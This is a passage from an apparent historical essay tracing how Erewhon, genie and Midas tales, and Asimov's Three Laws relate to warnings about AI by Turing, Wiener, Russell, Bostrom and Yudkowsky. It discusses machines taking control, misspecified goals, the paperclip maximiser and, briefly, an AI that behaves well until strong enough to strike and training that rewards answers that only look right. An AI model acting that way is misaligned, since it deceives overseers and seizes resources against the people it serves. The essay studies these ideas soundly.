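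It also treats influence as something that either happened or didn't, but one novel may have affected Szilard's secrecy and not his physics. A letter's content therefore matters as much as its date. The ratio of 30 applies to a letter that identifies where the idea came from. A letter that only mentions the novel, as Szilard's did, should get a much smaller ratio.

One can multiply the two ratios only if the memory and the letter are independent. The product is then 90, which gives a probability of about 96%. But a researcher who reread her old letter before an interview may be remembering the letter. Someone who has told the same anecdote for thirty years also adds very little evidence each time she tells it.

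Finally, the calculation ignores how the case came to anyone's attention. Historians looking for science fiction that shaped AI will find the researcher who credits a novel and miss the thousands who had similar ideas but never mentioned one. Almost everyone in the cases they find will therefore have credited a novel, whether or not it influenced them.

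## Erewhon and the tales of granted wishes in Turing's and Wiener's warnings

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both warned about intelligent machines within a few years of the first electronic computers. Turing referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Wiener to several old and new tales about magic. These stories appear in the same talks and papers as the warnings, so historians can connect them without relying on recollections from decades later. Earlier drafts and books can help show whether the stories inspired the warnings or only illustrate them, and so can checking whether each argument works without its story.

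### What Butler argued

Butler was a young Englishman running a sheep farm in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that *The Press* of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* had appeared less than four years earlier. Butler observed that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal or plant had ever changed, and he proposed treating them as a new kingdom of life. People keep and improve the machines that are useful to them, and this takes the place of the natural selection that acts on animals competing for food.

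Butler concluded that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" because people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves. He expected machines to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, and not to kill them, since machines would need people to feed, repair and build them. He thought machines were gaining power as more people spent their lives tending them. He ended by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

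In *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose people destroyed their more advanced machines centuries earlier. Three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*, give his translation of the treatise that persuaded them. Its author answers the objection that machines are not conscious by noting that the young earth, a hot ball of rock, showed no sign of consciousness either. He fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine, and wants to stop their development while people still can. He also doubts that human moral influence would keep them in check, because he would not much trust a machine's moral sense.

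Butler may not have believed any of this. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he would not name. He told Darwin in a letter that the book was *The Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. So he wrote the chapters partly to show how plausible a bad argument can look. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, lists Butler's 1863 letter first and treats the joke as a serious argument, summarising it as a worry about human extinction and a recommendation to give up machines.

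In the same preface, Butler corrected a small mistake about influence. Reviewers had put the success of *Erewhon* down to *The Coming Race*, an earlier novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton about an advanced people living underground. Butler replied that he had finished nearly all of his book before *The Coming Race* was first advertised, and had avoided reading it until he had sent back his last proofs. When he did read it, the number of small similarities surprised him.

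### The steps of Turing's talk

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, addressed a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, *The '51 Society*. The panel's regulars included Michael Polanyi, the chemist whom Szilard had known in Berlin and who was by now a professor of social studies. Turing was arguing against the common opinion that no machine can think for itself, and he came to the consequences at the end. His argument has four steps:

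1. People can build a machine that learns from experience, and can educate it rather as they educate a child.
2. Once such a machine has begun to think, it would probably not take long to pass "our feeble powers".
3. Machines do not die, and they could talk with each other to sharpen their wits.
4. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control, in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*.

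Butler is no help with the first step, because he never explained how a machine might learn. Turing had been working on that himself. In a report of 1948 he described networks that training could organise, and in his 1950 paper on the imitation game (the "Turing test") he proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it. The second step is a guess about speed. Butler also stressed speed, but he meant the progress of whole generations of machines, while Turing meant what would happen soon after one method started to work. Turing did not explain why it would be quick. (I. J. Good's later argument about an intelligence explosion supplies a reason.)

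The two men partly disagree on the third step. In Butler's 1863 letter, machines die, although their parts are reused. *The Book of the Machines* is closer to Turing. It notes that one locomotive already warns another by whistling, by way of the driver's ears, and imagines a day when machines hear for themselves and have a language as intricate as ours. Turing may have remembered this, but he had also spent the war working with machines that handled messages, so he could easily have had the idea himself.

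The fourth step is the weakest, since being cleverer than someone does not by itself put you in charge of them. Turing brings in *Erewhon* here, and Butler does explain how control would pass to machines. People come to depend on them until they can't do without them. If Turing had this in mind, his conclusion borrows a premise from the novel. But he said only a few words about the novel, and he made a similar point without mentioning it in another broadcast of 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* There he considered keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", said that people would still feel greatly humbled as a species, and compared the machines to pigs and rats that might supersede us.

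### Whether Butler inspired Turing

*Erewhon* easily passes the tests of time and access. It was forty years old when Turing was born, and he listed its machine chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. He had probably known the book much longer. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reports that Turing's mother recalled he was particularly fond of it in his late teens and that it "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. She published this in 1959, after his death. Her recollection is good evidence that he had read the novel. As evidence of the novel's influence on him, it is weaker than Szilard's reminiscences, because she was guessing about someone else's thoughts and said only "possibly".

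Turing referred to *Erewhon* only after a critic had mentioned it in print. His 1948 report had already compared the prospect of intelligent machines with that of being superseded by another animal species, which Gonçalves takes as the core idea of Butler's chapters, but Turing did not cite them. In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that a machine might one day write sonnets. Three days later a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the paper that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines "like Butler's Erewhonians". Turing may have been thinking of Butler all along, or Trethowan may have reminded him of a book he had liked as a boy.

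Turing may also have learned of Butler's ideas second-hand from P. N. Furbank, whom he later chose as his literary executor. Furbank published a study of Butler in 1948, the year he met Turing. Gonçalves compares the imitation game with a passage from Butler's *Unconscious Memory* (1880) about a toy mouse that imitates eating and washing so well that people would take it for a living thing. Furbank could have told Turing about the passage, but nothing shows that he did. The resemblance is also loose, since Butler's mouse fools people by how it moves, while Turing's machine is out of sight and answers questions in writing.

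Butler and Turing also shared an idea about how machines develop, which is a better match than their shared fear of machines taking control because it is more specific. In his 1950 paper, Turing compared educating a machine with evolution, and put the experimenter's judgment in the place of natural selection. Butler had put usefulness to humans in the same place. But both men had read Darwin or people who had, and Darwin opens the *Origin* with breeders who choose which pigeons to mate, so anyone who knew about pigeon breeding could have made the comparison without reading Butler.

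Turing's technical work needs nothing from Butler, and he rejected the Erewhonians' remedy of getting rid of the machines. Gonçalves writes that Turing cited the novel as an inspiration, but Turing's sentence only uses it to illustrate the kind of takeover he means. There is a better case that Butler influenced Turing's manner. Commentators have disagreed about how serious Turing was in 1951. Jack Copeland called the ending "comic-strip stuff", Diane Proudfoot called it gentle mockery with a serious edge, and Gonçalves reads it as satire aimed at intellectuals who thought that nobody could replace them. If Turing wanted to tease such people with a prospect he half believed in, he could have learned how from Butler.

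Turing uses *Erewhon* as an illustration in the talk. The novel may also have inspired his early interest in machines and minds, but the only evidence for that is his mother's account.

### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960 he published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*, and in 1964 a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* In both he worried about what researchers now call a misspecified goal, which a machine pursues as stated even though it differs from what its makers wanted.

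The article uses three tales. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which most people know from Goethe's poem or Disney's film, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the words to stop it. In Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation when machinery kills his son. He wishes the son back, hears something knocking at the door, and uses his last wish to send it away. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and lets out a genie who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. In *God and Golem*, Wiener drew the lesson that magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

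Wiener also gave an example without magic. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. To use invented numbers, if the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day and customers buy 600, the owner has 12,000 unsold bottles after 30 days and 72,000 after 180. A factory making 3,000 a day would have 72,000 unsold bottles after only 30 days, so checking more often may not reduce the harm if the machine is also faster.

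Wiener took this from his own field. A thermostat uses negative feedback. It measures the difference between the temperature of a room and the temperature set on its dial, and switches the heating to reduce that difference. If someone sets the dial wrongly, nothing in the loop detects the error, and a better thermostat only holds the wrong temperature more exactly. Wiener had worked on the control of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, and he knew that feedback that arrives too late can make things worse. This is the source of his condition about speed, that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

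Wiener drew the other half of his argument from game-playing programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers (draughts) program that improved by playing and had learned to beat him. It found moves Samuel had not foreseen, but it judged them only by a measure of success he had supplied. Wiener imagined a machine learning nuclear strategy the same way, through war games. If the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while destroying everything the country cared about.

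Let *U*(*x*) be how good a plan *x* is for the machine's owners, and *V*(*x*) its score under the goal they specified. The machine searches for the plan with the highest *V*. *U* and *V* may agree on every ordinary plan, so that the machine works well in trials, and differ only on plans that nobody thought of. A machine that searches more widely is more likely to find one of these plans, which is why a misspecified goal can be harmless in a weak machine and dangerous in a capable one.

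### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, in an article he titled a refutation. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, "it does not work by magic." Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. A program might change those rules, and a machine might design a better machine, but only after someone had told it how. Samuel thought that anyone who believed a machine could develop a will of its own had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

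Samuel still held this view four years later. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports him as saying that his program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that people would stay ahead of machines because they would have to understand intelligence better before they could put more of it into a machine. Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

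Samuel was right that the program had no will, but Wiener's argument did not need it to have one. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner by carrying out his instructions. If everything a machine does follows from what people put into it, their mistakes will affect what it does. By Samuel's own rule about derived intentions, a machine given a wrong aim will derive wrong intermediate aims from it without malfunctioning. That leaves the question of how well programmers can foresee the consequences of their instructions, which Samuel was confident about and Wiener was not. The later history of software mostly supports Wiener, although bugs have very rarely caused bankruptcies like the factory owner's.

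The word "genie" may have made this harder to see. Wiener used it for something that takes orders literally, while Samuel attacked it as something with a will, and well-known stories include both kinds of genie.

### Whether the tales inspired Wiener

All three tales are older than Wiener's warnings, and he knew them, since he retold them. His earlier writings show when he began to use them. The first edition of *Cybernetics* (1948) mentions the golem, the clay man of Jewish legend, as an ancestor of modern automata. In 1949 he used both the genie in the bottle and the monkey's paw in an article on the machine age that he drafted for *The New York Times*, which printed it only in 2013. A year after drafting it, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compared a machine that can learn to a "djinnee" that need not decide as people would have. By the 1960 article he was also using the tale of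 the apprentice and his broom.

The 1949 draft is the most useful of these because it records the idea early. Wiener writes that machines will do what people ask of them and not what people ought to ask. He then immediately says that folk tales have more to teach about powerful agencies under human control than sociologists' books do. He would not need to make that claim if he only wanted a vivid example, which suggests that he used the tales to think as well as to explain. But the idea and the tales appear together, so the draft cannot show which came first, and he uses the monkey's paw there for a broader moral, that people with the power to do whatever they like tend to use it stupidly.

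The monkey's paw closely fits Wiener's warning, because it grants the letter of a wish in a way the wisher would have refused. Wiener also lists the fisherman's genie, who fits poorly because he isn't literal-minded and simply wants to kill someone. If Wiener had taken the idea from these tales, he would probably have noticed that one of them didn't contain it, so it seems more likely that he already had the idea and was looking for tales to illustrate it.

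Other sources were also much nearer to him. Wiener spent his working life on machines that pursue a target, and the bottle factory makes the same point as the tales with nothing but a production order. Other people made related points without magic. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck interviewed, warned that a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in *Science*, worried about a computer that plots a highway from physical measurements and ignores how ugly the result will be. (They may have read Wiener, so this does not prove that they got there on their own.)

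Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) came closer to Wiener's argument than any of the tales. In it, robots that must serve people and guard them from harm end up forbidding almost everything and operating on the brains of those who object. lukeprog's timeline lists the story as an early case of "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for carrying out a goal in a way that the people who set it never intended, but leaves Wiener out. There is no sign that Wiener had read Williamson, so the story counts as an anticipation of his argument.

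Wiener used the tales mainly as illustrations. They may have helped him notice that an old moral applied to his machines, and the draft is fair evidence that he valued them as more than decoration, but his argument does not depend on them.

### Genies that understand, and King Midas

In his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the risks of advanced AI, replaced the genie with an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which repeatedly resets time until a stated result occurs. Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so instead of telling it to save her, you ask for her to quickly get far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and each added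 condition still leaves other bad outcomes possible. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The pump has no mind, so it can't be malicious or stupid. Yudkowsky removed the part of the tale that misleads people and kept the part he needed, which suggests he already knew what he needed from it.

Critics objected that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people meant. A machine that could take over the world's factories, for example, would surely know that nobody wanted to die to meet a production target. The usual answer is that a machine, like a genie, may understand a wish perfectly and not care, because understanding a goal doesn't mean adopting it. Its makers have to set its aims, or the process that will shape them, before it can understand what they want, and once it does understand, it may have no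 reason to change.

This answer shows that understanding does not guarantee obedience, but not that a system that understands people will disobey them. Better understanding would help if developers can make a system's aims depend on its understanding of what people mean, so the main question is whether they can do so reliably. The example also needs updating for present-day language models, which usually take a request in its ordinary sense. With these models, the problem of literal interpretation more often lies in the scoring that developers use in training, which may reward an answer for looking right even if it is wrong.

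Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then could not eat. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he calls the failure to state one's true objective the King Midas problem. He also quotes Wiener's 1960 sentence about the purpose we really desire, so the idea has a documented source other than the myth, and Midas is an illustration. Russell's technical version concerns what an objective leaves out, as Midas's wish left out food. A system that maximises a quantity depending on only some features of the world will often push the other features to extremes if that helps even slightly.

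The tales fail in different ways, and people who cite them together tend to run these together.

| Tale | What goes wrong | Does the granter mean harm? | Nearest problem in a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorcerer's apprentice | The boy can start the broom but not stop it | No | People have no working way to interrupt it |
| The monkey's paw | The wish comes true by a horrible route | Partly: the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to teach people not to meddle with fate | The objective leaves out limits on how to reach it |
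| The fisherman and the genie | The genie wants to kill the man who freed him | Yes | A machine that is hostile to people |
| King Midas | He gets exactly what he asked for | No: the god is repaying a kindness | The objective itself is a mistake |

The genie's malice is the most misleading part of these tales. A wicked genie looks for the reading of a wish that will hurt most, so a listener may expect a machine to do the same, or may dismiss the warning because machines do not hate anyone. An optimiser chooses whichever plan scores best, harmful or not. Storytellers also need a moral, so the wisher is usually greedy or careless and could have avoided the trouble by wishing for less. Engineers can misspecify a goal even when they are modest and careful. Storytellers often provide a way out too, as when the sorcerer comes home or Midas washes off his gift in a river.

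### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example of a misspecified goal has a superintelligence in place of a genie. In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom described a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It harms people because they are in the way or are made of something it can use, not because it dislikes them.

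People disagree about who first thought of the paperclip story and what its moral is. Bostrom's paper is usually cited as the first published statement, but some credit Yudkowsky, who was discussing the same kind of machine with Bostrom and others on internet mailing lists in those years. Many readers take it as a story about a careless order to a factory, a larger version of Wiener's bottle factory. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose makers tried to give it a sensible goal but whose training left it with a pointless one. In his version, nobody ever asked for paperclips.

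In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the British AI researcher Yorick Wilks argues that science fiction was a motivation for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He brings up the sorcerer's apprentice when he dismisses the paperclip example as implausible. Bostrom also describes an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to strike. Wilks concedes that Bostrom mentions no science fiction, but finds it "hard not to see" HAL 9000 behind the passage. Skinner complained about this kind of reasoning.

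No letter, draft or statement by either man is known to name a story as the source of the paperclips, and there are good candidates outside fiction. Marvin Minsky had suggested that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over the earth's resources to build more computers. Yudkowsky discussed this in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, two years before Bostrom's paper. Minsky's example differs from the paperclip one only in what the machine makes, since both involve a harmless goal, an unlimited demand for resources and no malice.

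The paperclip maximiser is a useful control because it would pass a careless version of the tests. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" came first, Bostrom and Yudkowsky almost certainly knew it, and a broom that won't stop fetching water resembles a factory that won't stop making paperclips. Almost any idea about machines that follow orders too well would pass in the same way, because nearly everyone knows the tale. In 1964, when Burck wanted an image of inventions overwhelming their makers, the apprentice was the first he used. For a story this famous, access and a general resemblance are almost worthless as evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a record from the time or an odd detail in common, and the paperclip maximiser has neither.

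The record is incomplete, however. Many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published first came up on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, and according to lukeprog, subscribers agreed to keep its early discussions private. In August 1999, the subscriber Fineman (1999) posted the last of Butler's machine chapters to the list under the title *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*, so other subscribers could have read it there. But Butler's machines come to rule because people find them so useful, and his argument doesn't involve a machine pursuing a single goal to the end.

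## Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known scheme in fiction for making an intelligent machine safe. Asimov (1920–1992), an American novelist and biochemist, first set out all three in a story published in March 1942, and engineers, philosophers and a parliament have cited them since. Unlike Wiener's tales, which only warn of a danger, the laws propose a remedy that a designer can copy, alter or reject. Copies tend to echo the laws' wording, so some later uses are unusually easy to trace to them.

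### The robot in "Runaround"

The story was "Runaround", in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives the full text of the laws, which amount to this:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm "through inaction".
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

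In the story, two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the cells that protect their base from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool several miles away. Speedy doesn't come back, and the men find him running round and round the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk. Powell works out why:

1. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly.
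2. Speedy is an expensive model, and his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law.
3. Gases near the pool could damage him, and the danger grows as he gets closer.
4. Far from the pool the order wins and he advances. Close to it self-protection wins and he retreats. At one distance in between the two balance, and he runs along the circle of points at that distance.

It takes both the casual order and the strengthened Third Law to trap Speedy, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose the danger is 10 at the pool and falls by 1 with each kilometre. A casual order pulls a robot toward the pool with a strength of 12, and a firm one with a strength of 40. The push away from the pool is the danger multiplied by the weight of the robot's Third Law. For an ordinary robot, that weight is 1, so the push never exceeds 10 and even a casual order gets it to the pool. Speedy's weight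 is 3, so the push at the pool is 30. A firm order would still overcome that, but a casual one leaves him at the distance *r* where 3 × (10 − *r*) = 12, which is 6 kilometres from the pool.

The men try to drive Speedy home by scattering a chemical that gives off more of the harmful gas, but this only moves the balance point outwards. (Adding 2 to the danger everywhere puts the circle at 8 kilometres.) Then Powell walks out into the sunlight, where the heat will kill him unless Speedy helps. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy stops circling and rescues him.

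Read literally, the laws do not allow this deadlock. The Third Law gives way whenever it conflicts with the Second, so Speedy should walk into the gas and take the damage. The plot works only if the laws are forces of different strengths that the robot adds up. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make this point in the 2020 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and suggest that Asimov, writing before digital computers, had something like analogue control in mind. People who criticise or copy the laws nearly always mean the three sentences, which describe a different scheme from the one in the story.

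### Who thought of the laws

Asimov credited the laws to John W. Campbell, his editor at *Astounding*. According to the Encyclopedia, Asimov said that Campbell formulated all three in a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell felt that they were already implicit in the robot stories. The novelist Greg Bear, in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, likewise says that Campbell abstracted the rules from the stories and presented them already worked out. Randall Garrett, a writer who knew both men, later suggested that they had made the laws together in a kind of symbiosis, and Asimov gladly accepted the idea.

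Each man credited the other, which is a reason to think both were sincere. But Hollins and colleagues found that people also mistakenly credit their own ideas to a partner, so both men could still be wrong.

Asimov gave his own account in a question-and-answer essay that circulates online as *Asimov's 'Robotics' FAQ*. *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) quotes the same essay and dates it to 1980. Asimov wrote that he had the concept all along but "wasn't smart enough to put it into the proper words", and he listed the places where he had come close to it.

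| Story | In print | What it contains | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robbie" (first called "Strange Playfellow") | September 1940 | A character says the robot can't help being "faithful and loving and kind", because its makers built it that way | First |
| "Reason" | April 1941 | "Those robots are guaranteed to be subordinate" | Second |
| "Liar!" | May 1941 | "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way", even if another human orders it | First, and its priority over the Second |
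| "Runaround" | March 1942 | The three laws, numbered and ranked | All three |

Only what Asimov wrote before December 1940 can show that he had the laws before Campbell stated them. "Robbie" qualifies, since he wrote it in May 1939, but "faithful and loving and kind" would do equally well for a spaniel. As a first draft of the First Law it is only an adumbration, in Merton's sense. (Readers of the 1950 collection *I, Robot* will find the First Law mentioned by name in "Robbie". Asimov added that when he revised the story for the book.)

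Asimov had probably finished "Reason" by December too, given how long magazines took to print a story. But its line about subordinate robots is odd evidence, because the story is about a robot that decides people could not have made it and stops taking their orders. If Campbell got the Second Law from "Reason", he got it from the characters' expectation that robots would obey.

Of the three, "Liar!" has by far the closest wording but is the least useful, because its "fundamental law" may be Campbell's. In his memoir *In Memory Yet Green* (1979), Asimov dated the conversation to 23 December 1940, when he and Campbell were discussing the plot of "Liar!"

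The essay's dates also pose a small problem. It connects Campbell's statement of the laws with "Runaround", which Asimov says he wrote in October 1941, ten months after the conversation. Both can be true if Asimov used part of what Campbell had said at once and kept the rest until he had a plot for it. But he could get such details wrong. In the same essay he says he believes that the word "robotics", which he coined without realising it was new, first appeared in "Runaround", whereas dictionaries now trace it to "Liar!". The December date is more trustworthy than most remembered dates because he kept a diary from 1938 and used it for his memoirs, though a diary is weaker evidence of which man had the idea than of when they met.

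Garrett's version fits all this best. Campbell probably turned the idea into three ranked rules, and Asimov supplied robots that were safe by design. Nobody can divide the credit much more precisely without a record of what each man said. Later accounts add details without adding evidence. For instance, Brown says Campbell wrote down a list, but in Asimov's essay Campbell only quotes the laws.

According to the essay, Asimov disliked stories in which robots were menaces, and liked Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" and Eando Binder's "I, Robot", which treat them sympathetically. He saw his own contribution as asking that a robot meet safety standards like any other machine. The laws therefore draw on fiction for the sympathetic robot and on engineering for the safeguards. But he wrote that he had never worked with robots or computers, and had learned what he needed about robots from other people's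 stories.

### McGivern's three laws

Another story from 1941 is a good test of how much we can infer from a resemblance. In June, nine months before "Runaround", *Fantastic Adventures* printed William P. McGivern's farce "Sidney, the Screwloose Robot", whose inventors tell their robot: "You must be industrious, you must be efficient, you must be useful." They call these the three laws governing its behaviour. Steve Carper, who found the passage, suggests half seriously in Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* that Campbell may have noticed the story while checking on his competitors and told Asimov to expand one law into three, or that Asimov, who read a great deal of science fiction, may have noticed it himself.

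The publication dates allow for the suggestion, and two men who followed the magazines for a living probably had access to the story. But the details don't support it. McGivern's laws do not mention harm, have no order of priority, and could not conflict in the way that traps Speedy. The two sets share only the number three, the word "laws" and a robot. And if the conversation with Campbell took place when Asimov said it did, Asimov's laws were already six months old when Sidney appeared.

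It is no more likely that McGivern copied Asimov. Carper thinks McGivern could hardly have read the April *Astounding* and got a story into print by June. Carper cites the April issue because he places the First Law in "Reason", but Asimov and the Encyclopedia both place it in "Liar!", published a month later, which would have left McGivern even less time.

Carper counts at least 70 robot stories in the pulp magazines up to June 1941. If each had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of giving its robot a numbered list of rules, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. Writers in a hurry also tend to choose three rules. Two magazines printed "three laws" for robots within a year, and very probably neither author copied the other, though someone who knew only about the two lists might feel certain that one had.

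### What Minsky said about "Runaround"

*Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, a post by the American Museum of Natural History, credits "Runaround" with inspiring "some of the biggest thinkers" in robotics and AI, but doesn't name them. The usual example is Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Minsky said that after "Runaround" appeared, he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". He also wondered what robots would think about, and how to give them common sense, intuition and emotion. His statement seems to come from "A Celebration of Isaac Asimov", an article by John Markoff in *The New York Times* of 12 April 1992, six days after Asimov's death.

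Minsky doesn't mention the Three Laws or safety here, though people often quote him as if he had said that the laws led him to AI. He says that his thinking came after the story, and readers are left to infer that the story prompted it. He describes a lasting interest in how minds work, much like that of the interviewee in Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's study who wanted to become Susan Calvin.

The claim is fairly credible as an account of that interest. The story came first, Minsky was fourteen when it appeared, a likely age for reading *Astounding*, and his word is good enough evidence that he read it. But he was speaking fifty years later, in a tribute to a dead friend, an occasion that encourages generosity. In Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 profile in *The New Yorker*, Minsky gave a different account of how he settled on the subject. He recalled weighing genetics, physics and intelligence as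 a student at Harvard, and choosing intelligence because it seemed "hopelessly profound". The two accounts are compatible, since a boy can be curious about minds for years before he chooses a career. But by then he could also draw on the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had described nerve cells as logical switches. His first learning machine, in 1951, owed much more to them than to Asimov.

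In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky describes a mind as a crowd of simple agents that often get in each other's way. He proposes that when the agents under one manager stay in conflict too long, the manager loses control to its rivals. A robot built this way would not circle a pool for hours, as Speedy does, because control would pass to another manager. This resemblance is more specific than a shared interest in robots, and Minsky may have had Speedy's problem in mind since 1942. But Freud and the students of animal behaviour had also written about drives that block each other, and Minsky knew Freud's work, so the resemblance adds only a little to the evidence that Asimov influenced him.

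"Runaround" probably contributed to Minsky's curiosity about minds. No one has shown that it gave him a technical idea, and his statement is no evidence that the laws inspired work on safety.

### The laws as an example of what not to do

People who work on AI safety mostly cite the laws to reject them. In July 2004, when the film *I, Robot* opened, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI, put up a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". Brown reports that Michael Anissimov argued there that it is hard to "convert a set of statements into a mind" that follows or believes them. A robot that did not understand why a law existed might misapply it in a complicated situation, and a robot that could reprogram itself might change the law in ways its makers never expected. He wanted developers to build "friendly AI" that cares about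 people, instead of a machine with rules attached.

The objection about understanding is weaker than it was, since current language models interpret a written rule much as people do. The objection about conversion has weakened less. Developers now train models on written principles, but this produces only some of the conduct they want.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued in "Asimov's 'Three Laws of Robotics' and Machine Metaethics" (2008) that the laws are a bad basis for ethics whether or not robots can be wronged. She drew on Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which two louts order a robot to take itself apart and it has to comply because obedience outranks self-protection. If a robot can be wronged, Anderson argued, the laws make it a slave. If it can't, people who get used to mistreating it will still treat other people worse, as Kant argued about cruelty to animals. This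 second argument depends on a psychological claim that might be false of robots, just as cruelty in video games may not make players treat people worse. But designers also have practical reasons not to let any passer-by order an expensive machine to destroy itself.

Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, thought Asimov had addressed his laws to robots when he should have addressed people. In "Beyond Asimov" (2009) they proposed three replacement laws. The first is that people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second is that a robot must respond to people as their roles require, which Brown takes to mean accepting appropriate commands from a limited number of people. The third is that a robot may protect itself only if it hands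 over control smoothly, so a robot driving a bus may not save itself by letting go of the wheel.

Russell and Norvig ask whether a robot should let someone cross the street or eat junk food if harm might conceivably follow. The First Law does not account for how likely or how serious the harm is. Stopping the person may also do some harm, and when every option carries some risk, a law that forbids all harm forbids every option and gives the robot no way to weigh one harm against another. Asimov knew about this problem. The telepathic robot in "Liar!" counts hurt feelings as harm and tells people what they want to hear, which hurts them more. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), he added a Zeroth Law that puts humanity above any one human being, which lets a robot injure someone whenever it calculates that humanity will gain.

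Russell returned to the laws in *Human Compatible*, which proposes three principles for beneficial machines. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those are, and it should learn about them from what people do. The principles resemble Asimov's laws, but Russell warned that they were guidance for the people who build AI and not laws for the machine to obey.

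None of these critics needed Asimov to find the fault they describe. Eliezer Yudkowsky published the Singularity Institute's alternative, his proposal for friendly AI, in 2001, three years before the website. Murphy and Woods took the number of laws and the way each refers to the earlier ones from Asimov, but they drew the content of their laws from research on accidents and human error. All of these critics use Asimov's laws as a contrast, which is useful because readers already know them. The contrast is slightly unfair to Asimov, who needed rules that almost worked for his puzzle stories and wrote many books about how the laws go wrong.

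Some people, and at times Asimov himself, didn't take the stories that way. He wrote in the 1980 essay that people quoted the laws "in all seriousness" as something future robots would surely contain. Bear reports that Asimov was indignant when HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, failed to obey the laws.

### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. In a recital, an introductory clause that gives reasons for the resolution, Parliament stated that Asimov's laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", including robots with built-in autonomy and self-learning, because "those laws cannot be converted into machine code".

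The recital had no legal force, because recitals create no duties even in a binding act, and this resolution was not binding. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation, which the Commission may decline to do if it gives reasons. An earlier draft said that the laws bind designers only until robots become self-aware, if they ever do, but the adopted text leaves that out.

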